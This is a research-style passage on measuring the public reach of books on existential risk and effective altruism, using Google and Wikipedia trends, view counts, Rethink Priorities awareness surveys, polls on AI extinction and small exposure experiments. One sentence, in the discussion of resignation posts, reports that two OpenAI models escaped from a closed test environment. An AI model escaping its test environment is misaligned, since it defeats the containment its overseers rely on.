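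The collapse of FTX raised Wikipedia views of effective altruism much more than views of existential risk. Between 9 and 27 November 2022, daily views of the article on effective altruism peaked at about 20 times their baseline, compared with about five times for longtermism and twice for existential risk. Adjusted for the rise in views of existential risk, the increase for effective altruism was about tenfold. A rise in searches for "effective altruism" after that November is therefore poor evidence of interest in the book's subject.

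Searches related to effective altruism became more negative. Google lists other queries that people often make alongside a term. In the first three months of 2022, only one of the 19 listed for "effective altruism" was clearly negative. In the summer of 2023, eight of 19 were, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those eight concerned FTX.

Searches for "longtermism" have grown by a large percentage, but their number is still small. Exploding Topics' *Longtermism*, a page from a company that sells data on trends, lists a search volume of 2,900 for the word and growth of 1,800 per cent, which would be a 19-fold increase from about 150 searches. The page dates the trend's "discovery" to 25 November 2022, two weeks after FTX's bankruptcy.

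No comparable event study of *The Precipice* seems to exist. In 2021, an effective altruist found that Google searches for the movement's name had peaked in 2017 and then fallen to roughly their 2015 level. Any burst of interest in effective altruism that the book brought in 2020 was too small to change that pattern. However, the book is about existential risk, and some of its readers would have had no reason to look up the movement behind it.

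### Searches about AI and extinction

*Estimating EA growth rates MCF memo 1* (2023), by a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compares yearly interest in effective altruism with interest in existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The table below converts the memo's percentage changes into an index, setting each row's 2021 value to 100.

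| Subject and measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism, Google searches | 100 | 286 | 226 |
| AI existential risk, Google searches | 100 | 142 | 524 |
| Effective altruism, Wikipedia views | 100 | 331 | 242 |
| AI safety and AI existential risk, Wikipedia views | 100 | 91 | 285 |

Effective altruism still drew 2.3 times as many searches as AI existential risk, but the index doesn't show this because each row has its own scale. The 2023 figures are also rough because the memo used data from August and sometimes extrapolated the full year from the months so far. This would overstate the total if interest had peaked in the spring.

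Wikipedia views on AI safety and AI existential risk fell by 9 per cent in 2022, when *What We Owe the Future* came out. They more than tripled in 2023, when none of the four books came out. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

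Yearly totals can't show how much each of these events contributed to the growth. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found no clear jump in searches about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) when ChatGPT was released, even though its release is the obvious explanation for the growth. Those searches had roughly quadrupled over two years, but only to about the level of searches for colonising the Moon. The larger growth in interest in extinction may have come later, when well-known scientists and executives began to talk about it in public. Some of them may have read *Superintelligence* years before, but search data would record the interest their statements generated in 2023 without measuring any contribution from the book.

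Some changes in search interest have no known cause. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* (2025), a question on the forum LessWrong, describes a jump in searches for both phrases on 5 June 2025. Searches stayed high until 1 August and returned to their previous trend the next day. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation that opened on 6 June, but its length didn't match the timing of the drop. The spike started and ended so abruptly that it looks more like a change in how Google processed the data than a change in public curiosity, although nobody on the forum established this. A book on AI published on 5 June could have been wrongly credited with the rise. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September, and an analyst who used July as the baseline would underestimate any rise that followed.

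### Views, visits and viewers

Online works have much larger published audience figures than the books, but the figures count different things over different periods.

| Work | Published figure | Unit and period |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* website | Almost 1 million | Visitors in the first few weeks |
| Podcast interview about *AI 2027* | 166,000 | Viewers in the first few weeks |
| 80,000 Hours video on *AI 2027* | 8.9 million | Views by the end of 2025 |
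| Second 80,000 Hours video | 2.7 million | Views |
| Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Views on X |
| Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million | Views on X in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 100 million | Views on X within days |

X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen. Someone who scrolls past without reading it adds one view, and someone who sees it three times can add three. YouTube counts a view only when someone plays the video, but it counts the same person again if they return another day. If viewers of the *AI 2027* video had played it 1.5 times on average, its 8.9 million views would represent about 5.9 million people.

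Average watch time doesn't show how many people took in the argument either. The video runs for about 33 minutes, and the average view lasted nine and a half. Every viewer could have stopped at nine and a half minutes, so that nobody saw the ending. Or a fifth of the views could have run to the end, making 1.8 million complete viewings, while the rest lasted about three and a half minutes. The published average fits both cases, though 80,000 Hours can see the actual distribution in its own account.

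For the *AI 2027* website, Similarweb (2025) estimated that the average visit in October 2025 lasted two minutes and 45 seconds, and that 49 per cent of visitors left after one page. At 240 words a minute, a visitor could read about 660 words of the 71-page scenario in that time. Visitors half a year after the launch may have stayed for less time than the first ones, but the AI Futures Project's million visitors probably included far fewer than a million readers. The project's team also discussed the scenario on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on the conservative host Glenn Beck's show, and the website's figures leave out listeners who never visited it.

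The three resignation posts had very similar messages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, yet Coxon's had at least 16 times as many views. Between the two posts, in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of slowing development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Public opposition to data centres had also hardened that year. Lichtenberg thinks these events primed people for the warning, and adds that the size of an online surge can depend on something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first.

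He also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so view counts don't show whether a claim is right. The surge also makes it hard to tell what caused interest in the books, as FTX did in 2022. A rise in searches for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2026 could come from Coxon's post, the July incident or the book's first anniversary.

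Lichtenberg's article also shows how easily a count of views can be mistaken for a count of people. It first reports more than 100 million views of Coxon's post, but several paragraphs later refers to "over 100 million accounts".

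## Surveys of public awareness

Unlike view counts, surveys of representative samples can estimate how many people were reached and what they remember. No pollster seems to have asked the public about any of the four books by title, so the closest evidence concerns awareness of effective altruism, the word "longtermism" and the names of some of the authors. Almost all of it comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works with effective altruist groups and funders.

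### Why people claim to know unfamiliar names

Claimed awareness is the share of respondents who say they have heard of something, before any check on whether they have. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov reported that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* called this exceptionally unlikely. In its own survey that October, more than 12 per cent of people said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers had invented and that returned no results on Google.

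Few of these respondents are lying outright. Some give themselves the benefit of the doubt because they don't want to look ignorant. Others can roughly guess what "effective altruism" means from its two words and count that as having heard of it, even when the instructions tell them not to. Some confuse it with reciprocal altruism, a concept from biology. Members of paid online panels may also tick more boxes because they suspect that the first question decides who gets invited to a longer, paid survey.

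### How researchers check a claim

The organisation's first large national survey, in April 2022, had 6,130 American respondents. They first ticked the terms they had heard of in a list of 20, most of which had nothing to do with charity or philosophy, so that respondents wouldn't infer the meaning of "effective altruism" from the list. Those who ticked "effective altruism" then rated their own understanding of it, explained it in their own words and said where they had come across it. Two coders read the explanations without seeing the respondents' demographic details.

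An explanation met the stringent standard if someone who had never encountered effective altruism would be very unlikely to write it. Mentioning the use of evidence to do the most good with one's donations or career was enough, and naming the philosopher Peter Singer, who has long promoted the movement, counted in a respondent's favour. The permissive standard also included vaguer answers that probably came from real familiarity. One of the researchers explained in a comment on *Pulse 2024* that the two standards reflect how confident the coders were that a person had encountered the idea, not how much the person knew about it. An answer full of mistakes could meet the stringent standard if only someone who had heard of the movement could have made them.

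The checks produce errors in both directions. People who heard of effective altruism once and forgot what it was will fail them. But the term's meaning is easy to guess, and many respondents wrote a fair definition while admitting that they were working it out from the two words. Others seem to have looked it up. The list of terms included "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term that only 2.8 per cent of the whole sample claimed to know, compared with 10.4 per cent of those who passed the stringent check for effective altruism. Removing everyone who claimed to know it would cut the number who passed either check by about a tenth. The researchers concluded that even their stricter figure was probably too high.

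### Awareness of effective altruism, 2022 to 2025

Rethink Priorities has published four national estimates. The last two come from a repeated survey called Pulse.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Claimed | Permissive check | Stringent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% (about 2–3%) |
| 6 October 2023 | 1,300, split between two question formats | 16% (13.0–20.4%) | 3% (1.7–4.4%) | About 1% |
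| 25 July–16 September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% or less |

The brackets give 95 per cent intervals. Changes in method are a better explanation than forgetting for the fall in measured awareness of effective altruism in the table. Otherwise, most of the Americans who knew about the movement in 2022 must have forgotten it by 2024, which is hard to believe because it had been at the centre of a famous fraud case in between.

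The 2022 respondents came from Prolific, a platform for research participants. The 2024 survey used CloudResearch, which recruits from a range of online panels, according to the methods section of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*. The researchers dropped 317 people at the last stage of quality control, some for repeatedly claiming to know invented items and others for failing to recognise items that almost everyone knows. They also stopped counting definitions copied or lightly paraphrased from the internet, and had a language model code the answers alongside a human. In 2024, only people who said they had at least a basic understanding of the term had to explain it, but this probably made little difference, because applying the same rule to the 2022 data had barely changed the results.

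Claimed awareness of other things fell too. The share claiming to know "globally neutral advocacy" dropped from over 12 per cent in 2023 to 8 per cent in 2024, about the same number of percentage points as the drop for effective altruism. Forgetting cannot explain this drop, because the phrase was made up. The share who said they had heard of Sam Harris, a popular podcaster and author, also fell, from about 20 per cent in 2022 to 12 per cent in 2025. The later samples probably contained fewer people who readily claim to recognise names and phrases.

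The timing of the surveys also limits what they can show about the books. The 2022 survey took place about four months before *What We Owe the Future* came out, so it could serve as a baseline. The researchers said at the time that they wanted to see whether new books would raise the numbers. The next published estimate came nearly 14 months after publication and 11 months after the collapse of FTX. By then any burst of awareness from the book could have faded, as the burst of Google searches had. The organisation ran other polls in between and reported no dramatic increase, but its post did not give separate figures for those polls.

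The 2024 and 2025 surveys are much more alike in method, and Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between them. Both came after *What We Owe the Future* and before Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the best-matched pair of surveys does not span either book's launch. The researchers planned a third wave of Pulse for later in 2025, close to the launch of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. No results seem to be public, and there is no sign of a comparable awareness survey from 2026.

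### MacAskill, Bostrom and the word "longtermism"

The surveys also asked about individuals. In April 2022, 2.1 per cent of American adults said they had heard of William MacAskill, compared with 11.2 per cent for Singer. The researchers did not follow up these claims as they did for effective altruism. Singer was already well known for his work on animals and for controversies over his views on disability. In 2024, after the bestseller placing, the magazine profiles and the podcast interviews, about 2 per cent claimed to know of MacAskill, similar to the figures for Bostrom and for "Jim Spacer", a person the researchers had made up.

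By early 2025, respondents were still about as likely to claim to have heard of MacAskill or Bostrom as of an invented name, while 20 per cent claimed to have heard of Sam Bankman-Fried and 18 per cent of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Recognition of OpenAI had risen by seven percentage points in well under a year, to 62 per cent, so surveys of this kind can detect a large enough change in public awareness.

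In both 2024 and 2025, 5 per cent of adults claimed to have heard of "longtermism", compared with 8 per cent for "globally neutral advocacy", an invented phrase. The researchers didn't ask anyone to explain longtermism, but thought real awareness was much lower than 5 per cent. There is no comparable figure from before *What We Owe the Future* came out.

Awareness of effective altruism varied with education. In 2022, 11.7 per cent of people with a graduate degree passed the permissive check, against 3.7 per cent of those whose education had ended with high school. Of people who had studied at one of the 50 top-ranked universities, 4.1 per cent passed the stringent check, compared with 2.6 per cent of all adults. The researchers' separate work at elite American universities suggested that average awareness there could exceed 10 per cent. Students at such universities also over-claim awareness.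 In a survey at New York University, 40.7 per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but 7.4 per cent passed the stricter check.

These differences matter because future officials come disproportionately from such universities. A survey of the general public is almost useless for studying officials themselves. The US Congress has 535 members, so a random sample of 5,000 American adults has about a 1% chance of including one of them.

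### How many claims are false

Claimed and checked awareness together give an estimate of how often people who have never heard of a term say that they have. Let c be the share who claim awareness, a the share who are really aware, and f the chance that an unaware person claims to know the term. If everyone who is really aware says so, then

c = a + (1 − a) × f

Taking 12 per cent as the claimed share and 1.5 per cent, the middle of the permissive range, as the real one gives

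f = (0.12 − 0.015) ÷ (1 − 0.015) ≈ 0.107

Roughly one in nine people who are unaware of effective altruism claim to know it. Because most people are unaware of it, these false claims far outnumber the true ones. In a sample of 1,000, 120 people claim awareness, and about 105 of them, or seven in eight, are wrong.

The invented phrase provides a second estimate. All of the 8 per cent who claimed to know "globally neutral advocacy" were wrong. If unaware people claim to know effective altruism at the same rate, real awareness would be (0.12 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.08), or about 4.3 per cent, nearly three times the checked figure. The gap could exist because "effective altruism" sounds more familiar than the invented phrase and attracts more false claims, or because some people have come across the movement but can't say what it is. Both may be true, and the level of awareness also depends on whether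 someone who remembers only the name should count as aware.

The same calculation gives a negative number for longtermism, because fewer people claimed to know it than claimed to know the invented phrase. Real awareness can't be below zero, so people must be less willing to falsely claim they know "longtermism" than a phrase made of three ordinary words. The rate of false claims therefore varies by term, and an invented phrase gives only a rough estimate of it.

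The checked figures also rest on very few people. In the 2024 survey, 39 respondents passed the stringent check and another 34 passed only the permissive one. The first number could easily have been 30 or 50 in a repeat of the survey, just by chance. In the October 2023 survey, the figure of about 1 per cent for one question format represents six or seven people, if each format went to half the sample.

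### What a survey can detect

If 100,000 American adults each bought one copy of a book, they would make up 0.04 per cent of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. A random sample of 5,000 adults would include about two of these buyers.

To tell whether awareness has risen, researchers compare two surveys, and both have sampling error. With n people in each and a starting level of awareness p, the smallest rise they can reliably detect is about

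2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The factor of 2.8 combines the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. For a starting level of 1.5 per cent and surveys of 5,000 people, the smallest detectable rise is about 0.7 percentage points, or 1.8 million adults, which is about 18 times the number of buyers. For claimed awareness, which starts at 12 per cent, it is about 1.8 points, or nearly 5 million adults. Weighting the samples to match the population raises both thresholds somewhat.

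Each survey would need about 1.6 million respondents to detect 100,000 newly aware people against a background of 1.5 per cent. None of the published surveys could have detected an increase in awareness from *What We Owe the Future*, even if every buyer had read and remembered it. Flat awareness figures therefore can't be used to judge the effect on readers, who are too few to change the figures measurably.

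The survey results do limit how large the effect of publicity could have been. If several million Americans had learned who MacAskill was from reviews, interviews and magazine covers, and still remembered two years later, claims to know him should have been clearly more common than claims to know Jim Spacer, but they weren't. The survey could have missed a smaller group of one or two million.

### Polls on human extinction from AI

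Worry about extinction is easier to measure because so many people express it. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that respondents had just read questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter warning of profound risks. YouGov again found 46 per cent concerned when it polled another 1,000 people without those questions, let them answer that such an outcome was impossible, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction.

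The firm has repeated the question several times. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported a poll from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) compared results from March and June 2025. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. Most of the 2026 figures come from pollsters who used other wordings. These polls include one of registered voters discussed in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), one for Politico summarised in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

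| Date | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | Same | 36% |
| March 2025 | Same | 37% |
| June 2025 | Same | 43% |
| May–June 2026 | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
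| Published 30 September 2026 | Concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

The last three rows can't continue the trend of the first four, because someone can be concerned about an outcome, or see a moderate risk of it, without thinking it likely. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of the 2,064 respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A headline could have given 17, 37 or 63 per cent, depending on how many of these groups it counted. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) counted all three and rounded the total up to "about two-thirds".

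In the rows with the same wording, concern fell by ten points between 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered most of the loss. The rise from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June is only just large enough to take seriously. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, and if the March poll had a similar one, the margin on the difference between them is nearly six.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reported that concern had risen from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent among liberals, but had gone from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Alarming news or a persuasive book is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because either should have moved both groups. AI had become a partisan issue by then. That month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence, and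 President Trump rejected the idea. Still, in the Politico poll, 17 per cent on each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

Other repeated survey questions are about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. It was 50 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was probably published between those two surveys. Concern has kept rising among adults under 30, but among older people most of the rise came in the first two years.

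In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025) found that worry about AI's effects on people's lives and on society grew modestly between April 2023 and the summer of 2024, then nearly levelled off. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27 per cent to 19 per cent over that period, and was still 19 per cent in early 2025. A random respondent from early 2025 had an estimated 59 per cent chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, and a 51 per cent chance of being more worried than one from the summer of 2024, where 50 per cent means no difference.

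Much of this concern is shallow. In the poll Jain discussed, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but most of them (25 per cent of all voters) did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Only 6 per cent of all voters did. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2024 to rate ten causes by importance, existential risk and AI risk both came in the bottom half, well behind cancer research and mental health.

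Naming a vivid cause of extinction in a poll question also seems to create some of the concern that the poll records. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 43 per cent of respondents were concerned about humanity ending for any reason, but later in the same poll 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 per cent about nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about one cause of extinction should be at least as concerned about extinction from any cause.

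### Whether ideas spread without their source

Even when 40 or 60 per cent of people are concerned about extinction, hardly anyone may know the authors, because few people need a book to be afraid of AI. They have seen films about hostile machines, used ChatGPT, and heard company executives on the news warn about their own products. The fieldwork for the September 2026 Politico poll coincided with warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone.

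Direct readers are also too few to account for the changes. A rise of six points in the spring of 2025 would mean about 16 million more worried adults. If all of the *AI 2027* website's first million or so visitors that spring had been American adults who left newly worried, they would account for about 0.4 points. Popular works could have caused the rest only if their ideas had reached many more people than read or watched them directly.

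An argument about existential risk might reach people indirectly, leaving them with no idea where it came from. A viewer may remember a scientist's claim on television long after forgetting the scientist, who may in turn have met it in *Superintelligence* or at a conference. Most people who passed the 2022 checks for awareness of effective altruism recognised none of the movement's leading figures except, in many cases, Singer. If people who can define the movement don't know who MacAskill is, those who have only picked up a worry about AI are unlikely to know who Bostrom is.

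This explanation fits almost any result. Surveys would find high concern and low recognition of the authors if the books had spread their ideas anonymously, but also if the books had made no difference. A better test is whether the public has absorbed anything distinctive of a particular book. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from nuclear war or climate change. Americans in 2023 ranked the threats almost the other way round, with AI behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. When respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) could choose up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 34 per cent chose climate change. People may have absorbed some of Ord's concern about extinction, but there is little sign that they have absorbed his ranking.

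The October 2023 survey came closer to measuring whether people knew the ideas without knowing the name. Some respondents read a definition of effective altruism and then said whether they had already known the term, the ideas, both or neither. About 15 per cent claimed to know the term, but only 5 per cent claimed to know both the term and the ideas, so roughly two-thirds of those who claimed to know the term did not claim to know the ideas. The researchers did not report how many people knew the ideas but had never heard the term, which is the figure needed to judge how far the ideas had spread without the name.

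## What exposure does to readers

National surveys can't detect a change among a few tens of thousands of readers, so researchers who want to know how a text affects its readers have to study those readers directly. The most reliable method is a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign texts to people at random and compare their answers afterwards. The groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is very probably the cause. But the larger experiments on existential risk used only a headline or a sentence or two, and most people who read a whole book chose it themselves.

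### Names and descriptions

In three pilot studies, Rethink Priorities measured how much people like the vocabulary of effective altruism. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated items such as effective giving, existential risk reduction and longtermism on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". They were randomly assigned to see only the terms (690 people), only short descriptions of the ideas (696) or both (710). Longtermism did poorly in all three groups. Respondents chose it most often as their least favourite item and least often as their favourite.

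MacAskill had expected his weaker definition of longtermism to appeal to most people. The study's description was close to it but added that the future in question was "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", which may have put some people off.

"Global catastrophic risk reduction" did much better. When presented without a description, the term ranked just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving". Its description mentioned pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies, which make up most of the subject matter of *The Precipice*, but did not appeal to concern for the distant future.

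In another of the studies, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together. AI safety averaged 6.00 out of 7, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated that a person would prefer AI safety to longtermism about 78 per cent of the time, but to global catastrophic risk reduction only 51 per cent of the time. Since the midpoint of the scale is 4, the average respondent was lukewarm about longtermism, not hostile to it. Everyone in this study rated every item, so comparison with the others may also have lowered longtermism's rating.

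The remaining study tested starker wording on about 1,400 Americans. For each of eight causes, half the participants read a moderate description and half read a more controversial one. For AI, the moderate version was about making it safe through research and regulation, while the controversial version warned of threats that could cause human extinction. People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the gap varied by cause. There was hardly any gap for pandemic preparedness, even though the controversial version mentioned the destruction of humanity. The researchers suggested that COVID-19 had made such talk sound less alarmist.

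These ratings measure how much people like an idea, and someone can dislike longtermism while accepting every step of the argument for it. An earlier round of message testing by the same organisation found that educated members of the public reacted similarly well to longtermism and existential risk, so people may respond better to a well-written case for longtermism than to the word itself. More testing would be better than guessing how people will react. When Rethink Priorities asked users of Manifold, a site for betting on predictions, to predict the results of six of its comparisons, the favoured answer was wrong on four. The bettors' confidence implied that they would get about four right.

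### Headlines about extinction

Some critics accept that writing on existential risk from AI changes minds, but object that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

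The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they saw. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that each person has a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about a legislature, because a committee that holds its only hearing of the month on superintelligence can't use it to discuss discrimination by hiring software, even if every member worries about both.

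Worry may also not lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find little in stories about extinction that relates to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, based partly on a message test with 1,063 respondents. The researchers all work for campaigning or policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages work. That interest could bias them towards a favoured answer, but it could just as easily make them candid.

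Their conclusion is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. A headline about extinction can make readers more worried about it and still prompt fewer of them to write to a politician than a headline about their jobs would. Together, the results fit the polls in which many voters thought extinction from AI likely but few made AI a voting issue.

### An evening with one of the authors

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a Harvard study, came closer to testing one of the four books, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous survey before and after.

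Respondents twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but respondents chose between seven ranges, so a few people crossing a boundary could move the median by a whole range.

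| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the argument before.)

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the argument itself caused the change. But 73 of the 89 people already had at least moderate familiarity with the subject, so the event mostly reached people it was less likely to influence. Only two experts lowered their estimates, too few to support any conclusion.

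The study has no control group, which matters more here than in a study of factual knowledge, because people who have just spent an hour with a friendly author can guess which answer is expected when they see the same question again. A group that heard a talk on another subject, or a debate with a sceptic given equal time, would have shown how much of the six points came from Soares's argument. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

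The audience's answers before the talk are in some ways the more informative result. Ninety-three per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, a tenth of this audience's estimate before the talk. The wordings and dates differ, but a gap that large mostly reflects who chose to attend a talk on a book with that title.

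### From an assigned text to a chosen book

Experiments that assign a few minutes of reading can't establish how a book affects people who choose to read it, and they could underestimate or overestimate the effect. A book takes hours to read and has room to answer objections and build an argument for what a headline can only assert, so its effect could be much larger. But participants in an experiment read what they are given, while a buyer can give up on page 30. An experiment also averages over everyone who takes part, including people who would never pick up the book. Those who would pick it up may be unusually open to persuasion, or already so convinced that the book would change little.

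A lottery would get round most of this. Suppose that 4,400 people ask an organisation for a free copy of a book and it has only 2,200 to give. It draws lots, then asks everyone a year later whether they have read the book and whether they think preventing extinction should be a global priority. In this invented example, 60 per cent of the winners have read it, as have 20 per cent of the losers, who bought or borrowed a copy. If 34 per cent of winners and 30 per cent of losers now agree with the statement, winning a copy raised agreement by four points. But winning changed whether people read the book for only 40 people in every 100, so the effect on those 40 was

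(34 − 30) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 10 percentage points

This assumes that winning affects people's views only by getting them to read the book. The samples would be just large enough to detect a four-point difference reliably. With 500 people in each group, random variation could easily obscure a difference that small. Groups that already give these books away could run such a trial for little more than the cost of a follow-up survey.

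### How people first heard of effective altruism

Another approach is to ask people already in the field how they got there. Rethink Priorities regularly surveys people involved in effective altruism. In the 2024 round, 17.9 per cent of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 15.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours, 12.7 per cent from a book, article or blog post, and about 8 per cent from a local or university group. In the *EA Survey 2022*, personal contacts had a larger lead, at 22.6 per cent, and books, articles and blog posts accounted for 13.1 per cent.

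In 2024, 111 people named a specific book. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, his earlier book on effective charity, had about 33 mentions, and Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* had 23. None of the four books on existential risk was among those named most often. Another 65 people named an article. Three of them cited a *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill, which appeared shortly before *What We Owe the Future*, and three cited articles about FTX or its founder.

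Podcasts have introduced more people to effective altruism than any one of these books. In 2024, 136 respondents had first heard of it on a podcast, and about 69 of them named Sam Harris's show, more than twice as many as named *Doing Good Better*. Rethink Priorities found that podcasts accounted for 15.2 per cent of those who joined in 2020, nearly as many as personal contacts, at 17.1 per cent. Harris interviewed MacAskill that year and publicly pledged to donate through Giving What We Can. An author may therefore bring in more people through a podcast interview than through the book that led to it.

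People may stay in a movement for reasons other than those that first drew them to it. Respondents in 2024 also selected all the factors that had been important in getting them involved, an average of 3.7 each.

| Important for getting involved, 2024 | Highly engaged respondents | Less engaged respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62% | 56% |
| Personal contact with effective altruists | 61% | 27% |
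| A local or university group | 41% | 19% |
| A book | 36% | 18% |
| A podcast | 23% | 17% |

Highly engaged people were twice as likely as the others to credit a book. Books may produce deeper commitment than podcasts do, but committed people also read more of the movement's books, often because a group gave them one, so the causation could run either way. When Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked respondents what had most helped them to have a positive impact, 21.5 per cent chose the movement's books and 38.7 per cent chose personal contacts.

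All these questions concern effective altruism, so they can miss the influence of books about existential risk. Earlier data from the same surveys suggested that around 60 per cent of longtermists in the movement had previously put a different cause first. Someone who joined to fight malaria and switched to AI after reading *Superintelligence* would name a friend or a charity website, not the book, as their first contact.

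### People who work on long-run risks

A better source for this purpose is a survey that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects, ran in the autumn of 2020. Open Philanthropy invited people its staff and advisers thought likely to have especially valuable careers, mostly in longtermist work, and 217 responded. The staff member who ran the survey guessed that the median respondent spent about three hours on it.

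Open Philanthropy counted respondents' first contact with existential risk as well as with effective altruism. Bostrom's work introduced at most eight or so people, fewer than university and school classes, which introduced about 4 per cent of respondents. Friends, relatives and other personal contacts played some part in 79 of the 217 cases.

Hardly anyone seems to have found the field through Bostrom, but he ranked much higher when the question was what had helped people most. His works, those of Yudkowsky and those of Singer were among the strongest influences on several measures, alongside 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups. Open Philanthropy concluded that some individuals' writing had mattered as much to these respondents as whole organisations. It seems that many people already close to the field read Bostrom and took his work as a reason to get more involved.

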